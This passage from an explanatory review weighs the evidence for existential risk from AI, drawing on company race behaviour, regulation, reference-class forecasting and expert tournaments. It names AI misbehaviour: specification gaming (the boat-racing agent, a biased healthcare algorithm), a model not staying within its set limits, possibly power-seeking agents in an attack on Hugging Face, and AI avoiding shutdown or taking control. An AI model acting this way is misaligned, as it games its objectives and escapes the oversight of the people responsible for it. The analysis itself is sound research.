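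OpenAI's later conduct fits the theory less well. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and the Associated Press reported another pause in September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model due for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set. Kahn reported that Anthropic had paused some training too. A company would be unlikely to pause training or shelve a model if it thought a few weeks' delay could make it lose everything.

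Barkett and colleagues suggest judging whether an organisation is learning or drifting towards disaster by what leads it to change its safety policies. Changing them in response to new information about safety is a sign of learning, while changing them in response to competition is a sign of drift. By this standard, Anthropic's new policy looks like drift and OpenAI's pauses look like learning. But the pauses came after incidents that had become public or were likely to, so they don't show what a company would do about a danger that only its own staff knew about.

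The companies may also have had other motives. Vineet Nayar, a former chief executive of the technology company HCL, claims that AI companies talk about slowing down because they can't deliver what their valuations require, according to Business Today's *'Sher aaya, sher aaya'*. He offers little evidence, but a delay for safety can be hard to distinguish from a delay for commercial reasons.

Evidence from a handful of companies over two years could not settle the question, even if their motives were clear. Suppose that a company without close rivals has a 20% chance of weakening a safety promise in a given year, and that a race doubles this to 40%. Five companies over two years provide ten chances to observe a weakened promise. There would be four or more about 12% of the time without a race, and two or fewer about 17% of the time with one. The real evidence is weaker still, because the companies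 copy one another, so their decisions are not independent. There is also no similar group of AI companies without rivals to compare them with, whereas Bennett and colleagues could compare thousands of garages.

### Voluntary promises and binding rules

In September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and no court can enforce it. The companies signed less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face, a faster response than those to asbestos or CFCs, but the accord will be useful only if they keep to it.

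Other governments have gone further. Illinois has passed an audit law, and the European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that this duty depends entirely on what counts as a serious incident. The Act defines these incidents by results such as deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, so it may leave out near misses, from which airlines learned a great deal.

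The randomly assigned workplace inspections in California are better evidence for binding rules than for voluntary ones, because the inspectors could impose fines. But the inspectors dealt with visible hazards, whereas an auditor might examine an AI system for months and still miss the danger.

*Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) points out that AI mostly changes activities that existing authorities already oversee, so regulators have something to build on. The harder problem may be motivation. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes a "catastrophic mismatch" between leverage and interest among those who could govern AI, meaning that the people who could do most to control it may have little reason to try.

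Companies also try to shape the rules. In October 2026, Mowshowitz said that a leaked bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress was weaker than a similar proposal, the FRONTIER Act. Stigler would have expected such lobbying, but it doesn't prove regulatory capture.

### From recoverable to existential harm

In the outside studies, people could still respond after the harm occurred. For example, other biologists redid protein structures that had been determined hastily. People would not have that opportunity after an existential catastrophe.

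*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* divides the path to such a catastrophe into steps and argues that evidence for one step does not support the rest. People live in many places and conditions, for example, so even a global disaster would not automatically kill everyone. A simplified version of the path is:

chance of existential catastrophe = chance of a serious failure × chance that it spreads worldwide × chance that nobody stops it × chance that nobody can recover

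Studies from outside AI mostly concern the first step toward existential catastrophe, a serious failure. Suppose that racing doubles the chance of such a failure from 10% to 20%, and that three more steps must follow before catastrophe. If each of those steps has a 10% chance once the earlier ones have happened, racing raises the chance of existential catastrophe from 0.01% to 0.02%. If each has a 50% chance, racing raises it from 1.25% to 2.5%. Racing doubles the risk in both cases, but the increase is 125 times as large in the second.

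Even the doubling might not apply to the final outcome. The risk could more than double if a hurried company also neglected its means of shutting a system down, since that would make the later steps more likely. It could less than double if the company skipped minor checks but took great care over anything that could kill its own staff. Hausman's findings are about minor events at reactors, so it is similarly unclear whether they hold for meltdowns.

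Contained incidents are weak evidence about what would happen if people lost control. The attack on Hugging Face ended while people could still cut off the agents' access, so it didn't test what would happen if they couldn't. Like the shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger, a run of contained incidents can't rule out a substantial chance of disaster each time. More capable systems might also be harder to stop, so that chance could rise even if every incident so far had been contained. Barkett and colleagues add that after a large enough failure, there might be nobody able to work out what had gone wrong, the way investigators did after Challenger.

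Misaligned AI is AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from misaligned AI a speculative risk, because the true risk might be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. If misalignment is similar, research on AI systems could show whether the danger exists, but more studies of garages and reactors could not.

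Unchecked power could cause an existential catastrophe without any accident. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* notes that people might gradually hand over decisions until they had no realistic way to take them back. Earlier regimes have ended partly because people they relied on refused to cooperate. AI has not yet replaced those people, so there is no evidence on whether a regime that no longer needed them would be permanent.

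Poor organisation has the best evidence on the third test, because the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic resemble accidents in other industries. The evidence for competition is mixed. Anthropic weakened a promise because of its rivals, but OpenAI gave up time and a product release. The mechanism from the oil states has not yet appeared in AI. No factor passes the fourth test on outside evidence alone, because the studies can't show whether the harm would become permanent or remain recoverable.

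## How strong do reviewers and forecasters judge the evidence to be?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing to an official judgement of the evidence. It is the second edition of a report that governments requested after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, to give them a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with guidance from over 100 experts and a panel of advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

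They discuss competition mainly as something that makes AI's risks harder to manage. They write that rapid development "can create pressure" to put speed ahead of managing risks, and that institutions have more trouble becoming able to govern AI as a result. The word "can" leaves open how strong the pressure is and how often companies give in to it.

Bengio and colleagues are more critical of institutions. They say that companies have reasons to keep important information to themselves, and that there is no established pre-release check on a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. They also find little evidence on whether the industry's safety practices work, partly because few incidents are reported. It would therefore be hard to tell whether regulators are coping badly or fairly well.

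On market concentration, they report that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that in 2024 the United States produced 64.5% of notable AI models and China 24.2%. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls the market "highly oligopolistic" but also finds strong competition. The number of developers offering the best combinations of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically stayed in that group for only a few months. People who fear concentrated power and people who fear a race could both cite these findings. The rapid turnover counts against one part of the argument about priority races, the claim that a company with a small lead can already make that lead permanent.

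Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on AI's risks "uneven". It is robust for some present harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but for dangers that depend on future capabilities it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI, according to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, but they considered only evidence published before December 2025, so they could not account for the attack on Hugging Face.

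The report's contributors include people who disagree a great deal. Kapoor helped to write it and Narayanan was a senior adviser, but several people who are much more worried about existential risk also contributed, including Davidson, Hadshar and Kasirzadeh in the writing group. A sentence that all of them can accept is more credible, but it is also likely to be cautious, so the wording may hide strong views on both sides.

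Bengio and colleagues are more willing to borrow methods from other industries than to borrow numbers. They list several safety engineering techniques that developers could use, including safety cases (the assurance cases that engineers write for aircraft software) and diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes. They warn that not every method will suit every developer.

### A verdict from 2023

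*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) examines one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems develop unintended goals and then seek power to achieve them. Hadshar read the research, built a database of examples and interviewed six AI researchers, none of whom was a sceptic. She found the evidence "concerning but inconclusive".

She graded each step of the argument separately. The evidence was strongest for specification gaming, in which a system does what its instructions reward but not what people wanted. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. The system learned to go round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. In a more harmful case, an American healthcare algorithm used the cost of patients' care to predict how ill they were. Because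 Black patients had worse access to care, hospitals had spent less on them, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were.

Evidence from outside AI supports this step unusually well. Economists, teachers and doctors have all found that people judged by a number improve the number at the expense of what it is supposed to measure. For example, a school under pressure to raise its exam results may teach little except the exam. Researchers have seen the same mechanism in AI, so specification gaming would pass the third of the four tests, but it would fail the fourth because Hadshar found no catastrophic case and could not tell whether future cases would be catastrophic.

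The evidence was weaker for goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere. In one experiment, a system trained on mazes with cheese in the top right-hand corner learned to go to that corner, even when the cheese was moved. For power-seeking, there were mathematical proofs that many goals make power useful, but no public examples of an AI system seeking power in the real world. The researchers interviewed relied mostly on theory. Krakovna, one of them, guessed that theory made up about 60% of her reasons for concern and examples about 40%, though she said she was "pulling this out of the air a little bit".

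This verdict is now three years old. In 2023, there had been no case like the attack on Hugging Face, where people can argue about whether the agents involved were seeking power.

A similar review of outside evidence would separately grade the evidence for each factor, including competition, unchecked power and poor organisation. Hendrycks and colleagues cover several of these factors, but they use historical cases to illustrate dangers and don't grade the evidence. Barkett and colleagues compare AI with other industries more carefully, but only on how organisations drift towards disaster.

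### Starting from past cases

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to supply a starting probability. To estimate whether a new restaurant will survive for five years, someone might first find out what share of other restaurants did, before considering its food. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that starting this way usually gives more realistic estimates than thinking only about the case at hand.

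In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) applied the method to AI that surpasses people in general. His estimates of the chance that such AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on how he combined the reference classes. He calls the exercise rough and expects readers to adjust the results.

The table gives his estimates of the chance of extinction over fifty years.

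| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in products | Almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other suggested causes of extinction, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% |

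Some of these classes are much less convincing than others. Faulty brakes that lead a carmaker to issue a recall are a serious defect, but it's hard to see why recalls should happen about as often as extinction. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species class, followed by the other suggested causes of extinction.

The estimate also depends heavily on the averaging method. If one class gives a 10% chance and another gives 0.1%, the ordinary (arithmetic) average is about 5%. The geometric average, which counts a tenfold difference equally whether the numbers are large or small, is about 1%. Across all his classes, the arithmetic average is 3.75%, more than a hundred times the geometric average of 0.03%.

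Critics of the method complain of "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the set of cases that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. He finds that people who take the fate of other animals seriously as a comparison should be more worried about AI.

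### What happened when humans arrived

Many people argue that AI could do to humans what humans did to other animals. The evidence about animals comes mainly from the end of the last ice age, when many of the world's largest mammals died out after people reached their territory. Freitas-Groff treats the share of species that died out as the chance that any one species would. His results depend on which newcomers he counts.

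| What he counted | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Groups of related large animals (genera) lost after humans arrived | 67% |
| Species of large animals lost after humans arrived | 50% |
| The same species, averaged over all 8 great apes | 6.25% |
| The same species, averaged over about 450 primates | 0.11% |
| Island birds, for each mammal predator that people introduced | 0.58% |
| Island birds, for each plant-eating mammal that people introduced | 0% |

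The third and fourth rows divide the 50% figure by the number of species that might count as unusually intelligent. Chimpanzees and gorillas are clever too, and as far as he knows they have not driven any species to extinction. If the class is "species that are cleverer than what came before", most of its members did little harm. If what matters is being able to invent tools and cooperate in large groups, humans are the only member, and one case is very little evidence of how often such species drive others to extinction.

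In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt reviews the biology of extinctions linked to humans. Extinctions were rarest in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans, and most common among large mammals in the Americas and Australia, where they had not. Humans could live on many kinds of food, so they did not starve when one kind of prey became scarce. The changing climate probably worsened the extinctions, which took thousands of years.

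Some differences make the comparison more worrying. People have had no chance to evolve defences against AI, and an AI system would not depend on people for food. But humans live on every continent and, unlike mammoths, can notice a danger and organise against it. Steinhardt cites one study that found more intelligent mammals were less likely to die out in this period. He would also like to know whether intelligent species drive others to extinction more often, but he found no research that answered this.

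Nobody can estimate a reliable extinction rate from other human species, though they may seem a closer comparison than mammoths. Scientists still argue about how much climate contributed to each species' disappearance, and some of these species interbred with our ancestors. Neanderthals disappeared after *Homo sapiens* spread into their territory, and competition may have been one reason.

We can't calculate a rate from the history of conquest either, because nobody has counted the failed expeditions. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that small forces with a modest advantage in technology and experience could defeat much larger societies. Disease is an obvious alternative explanation in the Americas, where Steinhardt notes that it caused most deaths during European colonisation. Kokotajlo's third example, Afonso de Albuquerque, is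 useful here because he seized ports around the Indian Ocean whose people were no more vulnerable to European diseases than his own men.

### Control without extinction

Freitas-Groff also estimated what share of humanity's resources AI would come to control, using comparisons such as the share of land that humans have taken from other species and the share of wealth that governments and companies control. His estimates range from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%.

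These figures include resources that AI would manage on people's instructions, perhaps very well, so they shouldn't be read as the chance of a catastrophe. Freitas-Groff suggests that the risk of existential catastrophe lies between his estimates for extinction and control, because extinction leaves out permanent disempowerment and control includes outcomes that are good for people. The two estimates can't form precise limits, because the gap between them is very wide and a share of resources isn't a probability.

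### Inventions that did not kill everyone

His calculation for inventions shows most clearly how little a record without extinctions can establish. People have invented several things that seemed like they might destroy humanity, such as nuclear weapons, and none has done so. The observed extinction rate is therefore zero, but that doesn't mean the next such invention is perfectly safe.

One solution is to start with a belief about the rate and adjust it as each case comes in. Statisticians often describe such a belief with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). It works as if somebody had already seen *a* inventions that caused extinction and *b* that did not. After *n* further inventions, all harmless in this respect, the estimate is:

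chance that the next one causes extinction = a / (a + b + n)

Freitas-Groff used Beta(0.5, 0.5), a common prior for people who want to assume very little. The formula then becomes 0.5 / (n + 1), which gives a chance of 6.25% with seven past cases and 0.61% with 81. His published range is almost the same, from 0.61% to 6.33%. Counting many inventions separately gives the low numbers, and grouping them into a few categories gives the high ones. For example, nuclear weapons could count as one case or as three (fission bombs, hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles). He says the choice of how to group them is subjective.

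Beta(0.5, 0.5) also assumes, before any cases are counted, that the first threatening invention has a 50% chance of killing everyone. A more sceptical person might choose Beta(0.1, 9.9), which puts that chance at 1%.

| Starting belief | Before any cases | After 7 harmless cases | After 81 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 11.1% | 1.2% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 6.25% | 0.61% |
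| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 0.59% | 0.11% |

The answers in this table differ by a factor of about 100, even though everyone agrees that no invention has caused extinction. More cases would help, but the starting belief still matters a great deal after 81 cases.

Freitas-Groff also asked how high the risk per invention could have been before humanity's survival became very surprising. If each of 81 inventions had carried a 5.5% risk, humanity would have had about a 1% chance of surviving them all. With only seven inventions, the risk could have been as high as 48% each for the same chance of survival. Survival is even weaker evidence because, as with nuclear near misses, nobody would be alive to count the cases if one had killed everyone.

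### How often have catastrophes happened?

Steinhardt avoided some of these difficulties by studying disasters that have happened. He combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and looked for events that killed at least 1% of the world's population within ten years. He found 11 since 1500, which is a chance of about 2% a year. Events that killed 10% were about a tenth as common, so the chance of such an event in the next 25 years would be about 5%.

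He added another 10 percentage points to this for AI, based on his own judgement rather than the historical data. He points out that many technologies have appeared in the past 500 years and none directly caused a catastrophe on his list, which is a reason for optimism about any new one. (He classified disasters by their immediate cause, so the weapons of the world wars count under war.) But he thinks AI has more in common with epidemics and armies than most technologies do, because it can copy itself, adapt quickly and coordinate in large numbers.

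He asked what the worst events had in common and then whether AI shares it. This has an advantage over choosing a single reference class because it is closer to looking for a mechanism. He also found that many catastrophes had several causes. For example, famine weakened people before the Black Death reached them, and political unrest turned bad harvests into famines. This supports the idea of a risk factor, since some of the most important causes were not themselves catastrophes.

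However, the data can't be reliably extrapolated to extinction. In his figures, a disaster ten times as deadly is about ten times as rare. If that pattern held for a disaster that killed everybody, the chance of extinction would be 0.02% a year, or about 2% a century. At that rate, humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving for 2,000 centuries. So either the pattern stops holding at some death toll between 10% and 100% of humanity, or the past 500 years have been far more dangerous than the rest of human history. We can't tell which from historical records, because they contain no disasters of that size.

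### Forecasters who could not persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has tried to find out why informed people disagree so much. For *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), it brought together 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events over a few months or years, and 80 experts. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, with prizes for persuasive ones, but their forecasts hardly converged.

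For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute chose participants who disagreed more, 11 sceptical of the risk and 11 concerned about it, and had them study the question together for eight weeks. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

The sceptics relied more on base rates. They thought the world usually changes slowly and humans are very hard to wipe out, so they wanted strong evidence before raising their low initial estimate of the risk. The concerned participants put more weight on arguments about what AI systems would do if they became much more capable than people. They thought no earlier technology was similar enough to AI to justify such a low initial estimate.

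Evidence has to be very strong to overcome a low starting probability. Suppose both groups read a study whose result is twice as likely if AI is an existential danger as if it is not. Someone at 0.12% should move to about 0.24%, and someone at 20% should move to about 33%. Both have given the study the same weight, but they are now further apart in percentage points. To bring a sceptic from 0.12% to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. None of the studies of garages, reactors or dictatorships is nearly that informative about extinction.

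The institute looked for questions whose answers would reduce the disagreement between the groups. The best one was whether independent testers would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon AI will become dangerous.

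Events have since tested part of the sceptics' case. In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts from its earlier tournament. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI's progress, superforecasters by more. This is a reason to distrust the assumption that AI will develop slowly, but it has no bearing on whether humans are hard to wipe out. The institute also found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views about extinction, so the results don't show which side to believe about extinction risk.

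### Sceptical arguments and missing evidence

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda et al., 2025), a philosophy paper, reconstructs three sceptical arguments that often appear in the media but rarely receive careful treatment.

The first is that talk of existential risk distracts people from harms that AI already causes. This could be a good reason to spend time and money differently, but the danger could still be real. The second is that the real problem is human weakness, since people will misuse AI or use it carelessly. If so, research on dictators and accident-prone organisations becomes more relevant to AI, because that research is about people.

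The third argument is that a catastrophe would take many steps, so people would have many chances to intervene. It depends most on evidence from outside AI. The Montreal Protocol supports it, but Fukushima and the first months of COVID-19 count against it. Many chances also help less if the same weakness, such as pressure to finish first, makes people miss them all.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* is more specific about where evidence is missing. It separates mechanisms that researchers have observed, reasonable extrapolations from them, and existential outcomes, with direct evidence decreasing at each stage. It gives no probability of catastrophe, on the grounds that nobody has the data to calibrate one. It also states that accident research can't be applied to existential risk from AI without an account of which systems depend on each other, what could stop a failure from spreading,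 and what people would need to recover.

The paper also counts gradual disempowerment separately from catastrophes. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a worldwide catastrophe, one in ten such catastrophes would be permanent, and there is a separate 1% chance of gradual disempowerment. The total risk is then 2%, and an estimate that covers only sudden disasters would miss half of it. The forecasters in the 2024 study similarly omitted some of this risk, because their definition of an existential catastrophe covered extinction and permanent collapse but not a prosperous world in which people had lost control.

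For research, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* recommends replacing the question of whether AI will cause extinction with narrower ones:

- If an AI system behaves dangerously in some specified way, how often do people notice in time?
- If they notice in time, how often can they stop it?
- If it causes a specified disruption, how often can people restore what they have lost?

Researchers could begin to answer the first two with today's systems, although the results might not hold for more capable ones. They could answer the third for a hospital or a power grid. No study could run long enough to show that a loss was permanent.
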